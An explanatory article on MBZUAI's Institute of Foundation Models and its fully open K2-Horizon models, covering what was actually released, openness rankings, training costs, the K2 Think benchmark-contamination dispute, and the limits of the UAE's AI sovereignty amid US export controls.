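# Why MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models builds fully open, sovereign AI models

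## What the institute releases and what "360-degree" openness means

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) is a research laboratory in Abu Dhabi that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. It belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government of Abu Dhabi funds. According to MBZUAI (2026), the institute dates from May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Eric Xing, the university's president, founded the institute, and Hector Liu directs the Silicon Valley laboratory.

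Most developers of advanced models keep them private or publish only the finished product. IFM also publishes most of the development history. "Open source is much more than open weights," Xing said at a launch in September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak. In IFM's view, science needs people who can see the data, repeat the method and improve the result. IFM expects that if it releases everything, outsiders will inspect the work and build on it, knowledge and trust will grow, and more countries will become able to make capable models themselves. All of this depends on what IFM has actually released.

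### From an API to the full record

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts text well. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The most restrictive way to offer a model is to keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers. The company can change the model or switch it off whenever it likes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the final weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and no one can take the copy back. But the weights don't show what text the model was trained on. A fully open model also comes with the training data (or a way to rebuild it), the code, the logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points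 in training.

Each of these additions makes something possible that the weights alone do not.

If a benchmark's questions were in the training text, a high score on that benchmark means little. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team, IFM's model-building group, scanned its training text for eight-token stretches that also occur in benchmark questions. The team removed 88,625 documents with close matches, and another 8,462 from two collections where the work was still going on. The method misses paraphrased or translated questions. Access to the training data lets researchers run a better search, instead of having to take the developer's word for it as they would with only the weights.

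Code lets an outsider repeat the procedure, or change one part of it and see what happens. Checkpoints show how a model changed during training. In the second phase of training one small IFM model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, fell by about 28 percentage points and then recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The training loss (the running measure of prediction error) showed no matching disturbance, and nobody could have discovered the temporary drop from the finished model. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) also describes a more practical use for checkpoints. A developer who wants to specialise a model can start from an earlier state, knowing what the model has already seen, and is less likely to erase abilities by accident.

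Logs record training failures that finished weights do not, and a laboratory planning a run of similar size would want to know about them. IFM's largest model had so many sudden jumps in training loss that the engineers went back to an older checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, the first and longest stage. At one point they restarted the run from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and it got past the problem only after they rolled back further.

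### From LLM360 to K2-Horizon

IFM's phrase "360-degree openness", or "360-open", comes from a project older than the institute. In December 2023, Liu, Xing and a large group of colleagues published "LLM360: Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs". They complained that supposedly open models were usually released as final weights with little else, so other researchers couldn't study training without paying to repeat it. They released two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and CrystalCoder, along with the training code, data and intermediate checkpoints.

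K2-65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, followed in 2024. The research aggregator GCC AI Research lists it as a joint effort of MBZUAI, the company Petuum and LLM360.

K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters and a training budget of roughly 12 trillion tokens, came out in December 2025. The K2 Team's technical report, *K2-V2* (2025), presents it as a 360-open model "built from scratch", meaning that IFM did the pre-training itself and did not start from another developer's weights. With this release MBZUAI also spelled out what a model needs in order to count as truly open:

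- the full pre-training corpus, or at least its exact composition and the recipe for curating it;
- any datasets for mid-training, the stage in which the model learns from more carefully chosen text and handles longer documents;
- the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which example conversations turn the model into a usable assistant;
- training logs, settings and details of the computing infrastructure.

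The first item has an escape clause, and the second and third have none. That turns out to matter for the next big release.

K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* page lists it at 70 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. On 3 September 2026, IFM launched K2-Horizon, a set of six models, the largest of which is more than five times the size of K2-V2.

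### The K2-Horizon inventory

The technical report of November 2026 opens with a list of everything IFM has released. For the six models, the list includes 380 checkpoints, 58 logged training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. It also includes 23 quantized builds, which are compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware.

| Model | Type | Pre-training tokens | Checkpoints | Logged runs | Final weights |
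|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | Mixture of experts | 15.1 trillion | 68 | 8 | 758 GB |
| 36B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 21.9 trillion | 69 | 7 | 75 GB |
| 32B | Dense | 21.9 trillion | 69 | 7 | 70 GB |
| 7B | Dense | 21.9 trillion | 70 | 14 | 18 GB |
| 3.7B | Dense | 21.9 trillion | 68 | 11 | 10 GB |
| 0.9B | Dense | 5.0 trillion | 36 | 11 | 2.2 GB |

The names give the approximate number of parameters in billions. A dense model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so the flagship stores 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for each token.

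IFM trained four of the models on the same 22-trillion-token corpus with the same recipe. It also gave the 3.7B and 36B models identical batches of text at every step, and did the same for the 7B and 32B models. This makes it easier to compare models of different sizes or designs, because differences in the training text can't explain the results.

The data comes in five collections. The web collection is 5.3 terabytes. The other four cover mathematics, programming, instruction-following and a broad set of texts that demonstrate behaviours such as planning or weighing alternatives. These four are mostly text that other language models wrote, and they make up about three quarters of the release by size. The code covers data preparation, training, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards success) and evaluation. It includes IFM's own training framework,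 xLLM.

The institute releases its models and datasets under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The exception is the web collection, TxT360-v2, whose CC BY 4.0 licence also allows commercial use but requires credit.

### September's promise and November's list

Very little of this was available on launch day, at least for the flagship. MBZUAI announced on 3 September that every model was "released fully open, with weights, code, training data, and methodology". Reuters reported the same, and The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) repeated it in the headline. But in the flagship's model card, the page that accompanies the download, the institute stated that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the training code "will be released"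 (IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*). The card for the 36B model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, had the same sentence.

Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick, tried the links the day after the launch. The pre-training and mid-training datasets linked from the cards returned an authorisation error, and neither appeared among IFM's 17 public datasets. The cards were also inconsistent, since the one for the 7B model described the checkpoints, data and code as already public. To Cornelißen, it looked as though IFM had announced the release before delivering all of it, rather than committed fraud. The article advised anyone who wanted K2-Horizon for its reproducibility to check before committing.

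That seems a fair reading, because IFM did deliver most of it. By November the *K2-Horizon* report linked to 68 checkpoints for the flagship, its logs, the pre-training collections and the code. Going about two months without the training data hardly matters to a company choosing a model to run. The delay matters more for the claim to openness, because the headlines credited IFM with a full release when outsiders could verify only part of it.

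### Where a recipe stands in for the data

Even the November list has gaps, and they are of different kinds.

Some of the pre-training text belongs to other publishers. IFM drew on public datasets totalling about 9.4 trillion prepared tokens, though its models were not necessarily trained on all of them. It uses these datasets under their original licences and does not redistribute them. This gap in the release is fairly harmless, because the report names the datasets and the portions IFM used, so outsiders can get them from the original publishers as long as the files stay online.

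The multilingual text is harder to replace. It covers 17 languages and makes up roughly 7% of the pre-training mixture, and IFM does not redistribute any of it. Much of it comes from public collections such as FineWeb2, but the Arabic portion includes a corpus that researchers assembled from web pages, books, news and other sources for Jais, an earlier family of Arabic models. That corpus is an awkward omission for an institute in Abu Dhabi, and anyone working from the list of sources would still have to collect and clean the text themselves.

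IFM departs most from the 360-open idea in the later stages of training. For mid-training and post-training (the final tuning for particular tasks and behaviour), it provides pipelines, or programs that can generate the data again, but not the data it used. That data amounted to 106 million documents and records of AI agents at work, or 1.17 trillion tokens. Three quarters of the agent records came from IFM's own pipelines.

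Running the pipelines again would be expensive and would produce different data. Many of them randomly choose the style, difficulty and subject of each task. Several use large models from other developers, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5, to write and then solve the tasks. IFM also made about five million requests to a commercial search service, and the web will have changed since. Someone who follows the recipe should get a dataset of the same general kind, but they won't be able to search the text that K2-Horizon learned from or repeat its training on the same data.

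This falls short of the definition MBZUAI gave in December 2025, which required developers to release mid-training and fine-tuning data. K2-V2 included both. As Cornelißen noted, the launch material for K2-Horizon had already loosened the standard by promising training data "or" data recipes. The name of one dataset that Cornelißen could not open identified it as mid-training data. The five collections in the November inventory all come from the report's account of pre-training.

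Much of the synthetic text came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, open-weight models whose developers have not published the training data. IFM can therefore document K2-Horizon's history in great detail, but it cannot trace this text back further than the models that produced it.

The release still discloses more than a typical open-weight release, which includes neither the pipelines nor the data. The *K2-Horizon* report is probably right that data pipelines are the part of model development that open releases disclose least often. But pipelines and datasets are useful for different things, and the term "fully open" doesn't distinguish between them.

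### Is it the largest fully open model?

MBZUAI called K2-Horizon "the largest fully open model release in AI history". The claim easily holds against the best-known academic and non-profit models. The largest version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, has 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, has 70 billion. The European Open Source AI Index, last updated a week before the K2-Horizon launch, also prominently features a version of BLOOM, a 2022 model from the BigScience collaboration. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, less than half as many as K2-Horizon's flagship.

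Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is the difficult case. It came out on 4 June 2026 with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. The AI bench's *Nemotron-3 Ultra* (2026) described it as "fully open". IFM knew how large it was, since the flagship's model card compares the two models. If Nemotron 3 Ultra counts as fully open, K2-Horizon was not the largest such model even on the day it was released. The claim could still hold for the release as a whole, with its six models and 380 checkpoints, but MBZUAI's headline wording, "the world's largest fully open AI models", suggests that the claim is about the size of the models.

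The answer depends on the definition of openness. One public standard, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (White, Haddad, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds training and evaluation code. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets and intermediate checkpoints, among other things. K2-Horizon appears to satisfy Class II comfortably. Whether it reaches Class I depends on how far one accepts pipelines in place of the later datasets.

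Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, uses a finer scale. Its *Openness Index Methodology* gives up to 6 points for the availability and licence of the weights, up to 6 for the data and up to 6 for the disclosure of methods and code, then converts the total out of 18 to a score out of 100. The data score averages the points for pre-training and post-training data, so a developer can't earn full marks by releasing only its pre-training data.

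On 5 December 2026, Olmo 3, Apertus, K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 were tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* with a score of 89. Nvidia's highest-scoring model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had 83 and lost points because Nvidia had shared much, but not all, of its data. An older and smaller Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, had scored 67 when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the index.

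K2-Horizon was not among the first fifteen entries on the leaderboard, but the published rules allow a rough estimate of its score. It should get all 12 points for weights and methods. A strict grader might give its pre-training data 2 points for access, because IFM shares much of it but not all, and 1 for a licence that requires attribution. The post-training data might get 1 point for disclosure and none for a licence, because there is no dataset to license. The two data scores, 3 and 1, would average 2, bringing the total to 14 out of 18, or 78 out of 100, which is below K2-V2 and Nvidia's 83. A grader who treated a working pipeline as equivalent to the data it produces could give K2-Horizon 89 or higher.

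K2-Horizon can be called the largest fully open model only if "fully open" requires releasing all of the training data, which would exclude Nvidia, but K2-Horizon doesn't clearly meet that requirement either. The two are also less separate than their rivalry suggests, because Nvidia's published data is one of the main sources of K2-Horizon's training data. Of the 9.4 trillion tokens that IFM prepared from public datasets, about 7.5 trillion came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections.

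## How full release is meant to serve science and trust

At the K2-Horizon launch, Xing said that progress in AI depends on "the ability to examine, build upon, and improve the technology", according to MBZUAI. In a December 2025 post on *K2-V2*, the university similarly wrote of open-weight models that developers "can't reproduce them, audit them, or fully trust them". On this argument, full release should let outsiders do science they couldn't otherwise do, let them repeat the work, and give everyone better grounds for trusting it, though the evidence is different for each of these benefits.

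### When an ability appears

The final weights of a model don't reveal the order in which it learned its skills. *The Fine Line* (2024) followed Amber, the 7-billion-parameter model from LLM360's first release, through roughly its first 88 billion tokens of training. Amber's score rose from 38% to 60% on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible ending to an everyday scene. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, its score went from 27% to 25%. Amber was learning how ordinary situations unfold while its exam answers were still no better than guesses.

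*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used all 360 Amber checkpoints. The researchers gave each checkpoint contrasting statements, such as true and false or toxic and harmless ones, and recorded its activations, the values the network computes as it processes text. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two kinds of statement apart. Accuracy rose early in pre-training and then fluctuated, so the activations encoded these distinctions long before training ended.

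The team also tried to use this to make the model's answers more truthful. They subtracted the average activations for bad examples from the average for good ones, and added the resulting "steering vector" to the activations of Amber's chat version as it wrote. A vector from the halfway checkpoint raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68. A vector from the finished chat model raised it to 0.66, so the earlier checkpoint added very little to steering, although the finding about timing had required the checkpoints. Steering also slightly reduced general ability, with MMLU falling from 0.37 to 0.34.

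Other groups have used Amber alongside models from other developers, which helps separate general patterns from the quirks of one training recipe. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) used six Amber checkpoints, spanning 0.12 to 1.3 trillion tokens, and six from each of two OLMo models. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) compared 18 Amber checkpoints with OLMo and the Japanese model LLM-jp in a neuroscience-inspired study of learning. *ULPack* (October 2026) used part of two neighbouring Amber checkpoints to test a way of compressing the difference between them.

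Most outside research on IFM's models is about a small model from 2023, and published outside studies of the later K2 checkpoints are hard to find. Researchers who study how models change during training more often choose OLMo or Pythia, an older family from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) picked OLMo-2 as the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Pythia, GPT-2 and two generations of OLMo.

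Size probably explains part of this. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, and running dozens of copies of it is hard for a university group. K2-Horizon's 3.7B and 7B models remove that obstacle, but their full record had been public for only weeks by December 2026, so it is too early to conclude much from the silence.

### What caused it

Finding out why a model has an ability requires comparing at least two models that differ as little as possible. K2-Horizon comes close, with two pairs of models trained on identical batches of text.

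The 3.7B and 36B-A4B pair is probably the most useful comparison. Both models had the same peak learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. They also do a similar amount of computation per token, with 3.8 billion and 4.7 billion active parameters, although the larger model has almost ten times as many parameters in total. After mid-training, the larger model led by 79.5 to 73.0 on MMLU-Pro and by 81.3 to 73.3 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This suggests that a model benefits considerably from parameters it doesn't use for most tokens. However, the 36B model also has more layers and a new attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another, and these may explain some of the difference.

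*K2-Horizon* gives more prominence to another comparison, between the 36B-A4B model and the dense 32B. At the end of pre-training, the 36B model trailed by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks while using about a seventh as many active parameters. The technical report says the two were trained on the same data with identical settings, but it also says they saw the data in different orders, and its table of settings lists a peak learning rate more than twice as high for the 36B model. The 36B model also combined several design changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new attention mechanism. Readers can see these differences only because IFM published the settings.

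IFM tried three mixtures of training text on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The mixture rich in instruction-style text did best, averaging 40.5 across 13 benchmarks, and the web-heavy one did worst, at 36.6. IFM then trained a grid of 33 small models on each mixture and extrapolated the results to the size of its 32B model. At that size, the web-heavy mixture had a predicted score of 57.4, against 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, so IFM built its final mixtures from the web-heavy candidate.

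IFM may well have chosen the right data mixture, but it did not train the rejected mixtures at full size to check. Outsiders could use the released data to assemble something close to those mixtures. They would still have to train a full-size model on one to see how it compares, because the record of one training run doesn't show what another corpus would have produced.

### What it costs to repeat a run

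A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition needed to make a prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the weights. For the 7B model, this gives 6 × 7 billion parameters × 21.9 trillion tokens, or about 9.2 × 10²³ operations.

Converting operations into dollars requires assumptions, because *K2-Horizon* names the hardware, Nvidia's H200 chip, but doesn't give a price or say how much of the chip's capacity training used. By Nvidia's specification, an H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Training runs reach only part of that speed, so the estimates below assume 40%, close to what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model. They also assume a round rental price of $3 per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour).

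| Model | Pre-training operations | H200 GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,000 | $56,000 |
| 7B | 9.2 × 10²³ | 640,000 | $1.9 million |
| 375B-A23B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $4.4 million |
| 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 million | $8.8 million |

The 32B model costs twice as much as the flagship because it uses all of its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. The flagship's figure is probably too low, since mixture-of-experts models tend to use hardware less efficiently. It would double at 20% utilisation. The table also leaves out mid-training, which adds about an eighth to the flagship's token count, as well as post-training, preliminary experiments and failed stretches of training.

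A university group with one server of eight H200s could repeat the 0.9B run in about 14 weeks, but the 7B run would take nine years. Repeating the 32B or the flagship is realistic only for organisations that could already train a large model of their own. IFM has released most of the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, so anyone who repeats a run can download those instead of paying to generate them.

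Everyone else can audit the models by searching the corpus, reading the logs and running the published evaluation code on the published weights. They can also repeat part of a training run. Repeating 100 billion tokens of the 7B model's training would take about 2,900 GPU-hours and cost less than $9,000. An exact match would be difficult because the multilingual text is missing and the weights don't include the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. IFM started the flagship's second phase from weights alone and needed 1,000 steps to bring the learning rate back up. Outsiders could do the same, but they would be continuing the run rather than repeating it.

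No independent repeat of a K2 pre-training run appears to have been published. The closest thing to a test is LLM360's attempt to match Meta's LLaMA with its own model, Amber. According to *LLM360* (2023), the Amber team copied LLaMA's training settings as closely as they could, but Amber still performed significantly worse. Meta had described its data but had not released the prepared dataset, and the Amber team came to regard data cleaning and mixing as crucial. Their experience is a good reason to publish data, and a reason for caution about the K2-Horizon stages for which IFM has published only the means to regenerate it.

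### The first K2 Think and its critics

Hector Liu said at the K2-Horizon launch that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way", but that doesn't mean anyone has done so. The best test of whether people do check such claims is K2 Think, an earlier IFM model released in September 2025.

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported that a system built on a 32-billion-parameter model could match or beat much larger models at competition mathematics. It averaged 68.0 across four tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 67.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 64.4. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon replied with a post titled "Debunking the Claims of K2-Think". Their main objections were that the training data overlapped with the tests and that the comparison with other models was unfair.

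The ETH group found at least 87 of the 173 problems in one test, Omni-MATH-HARD, in K2 Think's training data. They also found about 22% of the problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The mathematics overlap matters a lot because Omni-MATH-HARD supplies 173 of the 263 problems in the mathematics average, which counts every problem equally. On the other three tests, K2 Think averages 81.9 in IFM's own table, behind GPT-OSS-120B at 85.4 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 86.0, so its overall lead came entirely from Omni-MATH-HARD.

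The fairness complaint concerns how K2 Think produced its answers. A separate language model first wrote a plan for each problem. K2 Think then wrote three answers, and an outside model compared them and picked the best. The rival models got one attempt and no help. Cheng and colleagues disclosed this and published scores for their model without the extra steps. Without them, its average across the four tests falls to 63.6, below the 65.8 of Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which is the same size. In the paper's summary, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless credited the performance to "just a 32B parameter model".

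Openness helped reveal the overlap much more than the unfair comparison. Anyone could have found the unfair comparison by reading the paper, and a company with a closed model could have published the same table. The ETH group could search for the overlap because K2 Think was trained on two public datasets, one for fine-tuning and one for reinforcement learning. With the weights alone, they might have suspected a problem, but they couldn't have counted the shared questions. They could still check only the data from this later training, because K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose pre-training data is private.

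IFM's correction was partial. MBZUAI's January 2026 announcement of K2 Think V2 listed decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data, among the improvements and described the new data as "fully decontaminated from downstream evaluations". It did not mention the ETH critique, which IFM doesn't seem to have answered directly anywhere else. In July 2026, the original K2 Think model card still listed the disputed scores for Omni-MATH-HARD and LiveCodeBench and labelled all its results "pass@1", which usually means a single attempt. Open data made it possible to find the error, but didn't prevent IFM from publishing it or ensure that IFM corrected the record.

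IFM was more careful with K2-Horizon. It searched the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks, although it removed the matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. To rule out overlap with the other benchmarks, users would need to run their own search, which they can mostly do for the pre-training data. But K2 Think's overlap was in the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for those stages IFM released K2-Horizon's pipelines instead of its datasets. The ETH group therefore could not repeat its check on K2-Horizon, which makes this kind of overlap harder to verify than it was in K2 Think.

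### Does a fully open model have to be strong?

IFM wants its models to be both fully open and high-performing. It titled its post on K2-V2 "Full Openness Finally Meets Real Performance", and K2-Horizon partly achieves this. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported that on launch day Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 47 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. That was 30 points above its predecessor. A day earlier, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62, third behind two Claude models.

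The flagship does better against open-weight models. IFM compared it with four recent ones: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. It came first or second on most tests of coding and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a tool-use test, ahead of all four. Its main weakness was expert-level science.

The 32B model looked much weaker at launch. MBZUAI called it "among the most capable dense models for local hosting", but in IFM's own *K2-Horizon-32B-GGUF*, it scored below Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B on eight of nine measures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 36.6 to Qwen's 79.8. These scores are for an unfinished version, and IFM said a final checkpoint would follow. Still, a company that chose it over Qwen in September would have given up a lot of ability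 for a training history it might never read.

A weak model can be enough for research. Amber lagged behind LLaMA when it was new, and people were still using its checkpoints almost three years later. But nobody can study how a model learns to complete long computer tasks if the model can't complete them.

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that having a model's weights settles whether people can run it, but not whether they can trust it, improve it or build on it. Without the training data, researchers can't study how that data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups. He also notes that major advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from published research that others could examine in detail. He wants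 universities to build fully open models because they can plan beyond a product cycle, publish work for others to check and pursue questions with no obvious revenue.

One objection to full release is that most users need only the weights. A hospital that wants a private assistant on its own servers has no use for 21.6 terabytes of training text. IFM's own work supports this objection, since it built K2 Think on Qwen's weights and used open-weight models to write much of K2-Horizon's training data. In its K2-V2 post, IFM calls open-weight models "the grassroots engine of modern AI".

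The reply is right about what people use directly, but it leaves out how they benefit from other people's checks. People who downloaded K2 Think didn't have to search its training data themselves, because a few researchers in Zurich did and shared what they found. It took only one capable group with a reason to look. Open-source software works the same way, since most users never read the code.

Money is a more practical problem for Landay's plan. Few university departments can spend several million dollars on a single training run, not counting salaries and failed experiments. MBZUAI can attempt it because it has government backing.

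## Building models outside the United States and China

Abu Dhabi's money serves a national aim of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as well as a scientific one. In January, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2 with G42, a state-backed technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Cerebras, an American chip company. They called the model "a major milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty". The argument is that if the UAE can build such a model, a country doesn't have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

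### What IFM means by "fully sovereign"

IFM has not published a formal definition of "sovereign". In its post on K2 Think V2, it called the model "100% sovereign" from the first stage of training to the last and described all of the model's data as "IFM-curated". It also called the model sovereign in its construction "in addition to" being open source, so sovereignty, which concerns who did the work at each stage, is distinct from openness, which concerns what outsiders receive.

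The first K2 Think was open but failed this test of sovereignty. Cheng and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already pre-trained in China, so IFM did not carry out the most expensive stage itself. They chose Qwen2.5-32B partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would show the effect of their own methods. They then fine-tuned it on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, an existing public collection of worked solutions.

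For K2 Think V2, IFM replaced the Qwen base model with its own K2-V2. The new reinforcement learning took about 250 steps, compared with 1.25 million steps of pre-training for K2-V2. The second K2 Think is therefore more independent than the first almost entirely because of its base model.

"IFM-curated" means that IFM selected, filtered and mixed the data, but some of that data came from other companies or their models. In the same post, IFM reports that it added science questions from an Nvidia dataset to the reinforcement learning data. According to *K2-V2*, about 16% of that model's pre-training mixture consisted of questions and answers that a model from the French company Mistral wrote from web documents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers in the example conversations used to turn K2-V2 into an assistant, as the K2 Team later disclosed in *K2-Horizon*. A model that learned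 to answer questions largely from an OpenAI model is "fully sovereign" only in a narrow sense.

### Who controls each layer

K2-Horizon depends on suppliers in several countries, and they don't all have the same power over IFM.

| Layer | What K2-Horizon uses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Web crawls, Nvidia collections, synthetic text | Many outside publishers, though IFM has its own copies |
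| Teacher models | GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | American and Chinese developers decide whether to release successors |
| Architecture | Designs from Alibaba and DeepSeek, with IFM's additions | Nobody, once a design is public |
| Weights | IFM's own | IFM before release, anyone with a copy afterwards |
| Chips | Nvidia H200s | Nvidia and the US government |
| Cloud | Compass, Cerebras, AWS, Nebius | Mostly companies outside the UAE |
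| Staff | Teams in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris | IFM, within the laws of three countries |
| Money | Public funding | The government of Abu Dhabi |

IFM's borrowed architectures are its least worrying dependence. IFM took the depth, width and attention layout of its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models from Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size, and its two sparse models follow a DeepSeek design. K2-V2 has the same basic dimensions as Meta's Llama 3 70B. Developers often copy each other's designs, and Alibaba can't take back a layout it has published. IFM also adds its own ideas, including the new attention mechanism in the 36B model.

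Data is similar, because a publisher that closes a dataset can't remove the copies that others already hold. The origin of the data still affects the resulting model. The multilingual text that IFM prepared for K2-Horizon included 512 billion tokens of Arabic and 753 billion of French. If IFM sampled the languages in proportion to the text available, Arabic made up only about 2% of pre-training. IFM gave Arabic more weight in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, making it roughly a quarter of the sample text. Arabic should therefore take less computation to process than in most models. But K2-Horizon still learned mainly from English, so the case for it as a national model can't rest on language.

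The teacher models matter more. GPT-OSS-120B generated at least 6.4 trillion tokens of the synthetic pre-training text IFM has released, and Qwen3-32B directly generated about 800 billion. IFM can keep using both models because it has the weights and their licences are permissive. It seems to have been careful about licensing, since it removed text generated by Llama and Qwen2.5-72B, whose licences carry more conditions, from the Nvidia collections it used.

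For the final fine-tuning, however, IFM used two newly released Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as teachers and found that they improved K2-Horizon's performance. The K2 Team describes a strong teacher as "essential". It also has methods for producing examples that go beyond what the teacher can do in one attempt, but they need extra computing and IFM reserves them for the hardest tasks. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights, IFM could keep using the teachers it already has but would no longer get better ones from China.

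Dependence on American chips is the hardest kind to end. IFM trained both K2-V2 and K2-Horizon on Nvidia H200s. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. IFM describes its training servers in detail but doesn't say where they are. Servers in the UAE would have needed American permission to import their chips, while servers in the United States would be directly subject to American law.

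A country cut off from new chips could keep using K2-Horizon for as long as its servers lasted, but it would struggle to train a successor. The flagship's full weights take up 758 gigabytes, so it can run on a single server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Pre-training it took roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would take the same server about 21 years.

The cloud layer is easier to replace. Customers can use K2-Horizon through Compass, Cerebras, Amazon's AWS or Nebius instead of running it themselves, according to 商傳媒's *EleutherAI 發布業界最大開源 AI 模型艦隊 助推全球研發* (2026), a Taiwanese report that confuses IFM with the American group EleutherAI. Compass belongs to G42's cloud business, Nebius is Dutch, and the other two are American. IFM also backs up its checkpoints to Amazon's storage and publishes them through Hugging Face, another American company. Any of these companies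 could drop K2-Horizon, but the weights are public, so another company could host it instead.

Expertise is harder to reproduce. Xing was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University before he moved to Abu Dhabi in 2020. One of IFM's main laboratories is in Silicon Valley, which gives it access to experienced engineers who might not want to move to the Gulf. Funding is the only input that comes entirely from Abu Dhabi. Part of the knowledge behind a "sovereign" model is in California, where US rules could restrict what the staff may work on or share.

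### A year of closing doors

The argument for building models elsewhere became more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

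The department worried that someone might have found a way around the safeguards against using the models for cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that the concern was serious but think the order did lasting damage to trust. They say that the order was the first US export control applied to an AI model instead of to chips, and that the administration then extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

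The ban on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the ban on 30 June after a review and after working with Anthropic. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

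On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the order, but the models themselves can't have been, since nobody could train a model like GLM-5.2 that quickly. The order probably affected the timing and the advertising, which suggests that sellers expected buyers to care about it.

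For many buyers, the obvious alternative to an American model was a Chinese one. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They also list the UAE's K2 Think among the national systems built on Qwen, but that description had been out of date since January.

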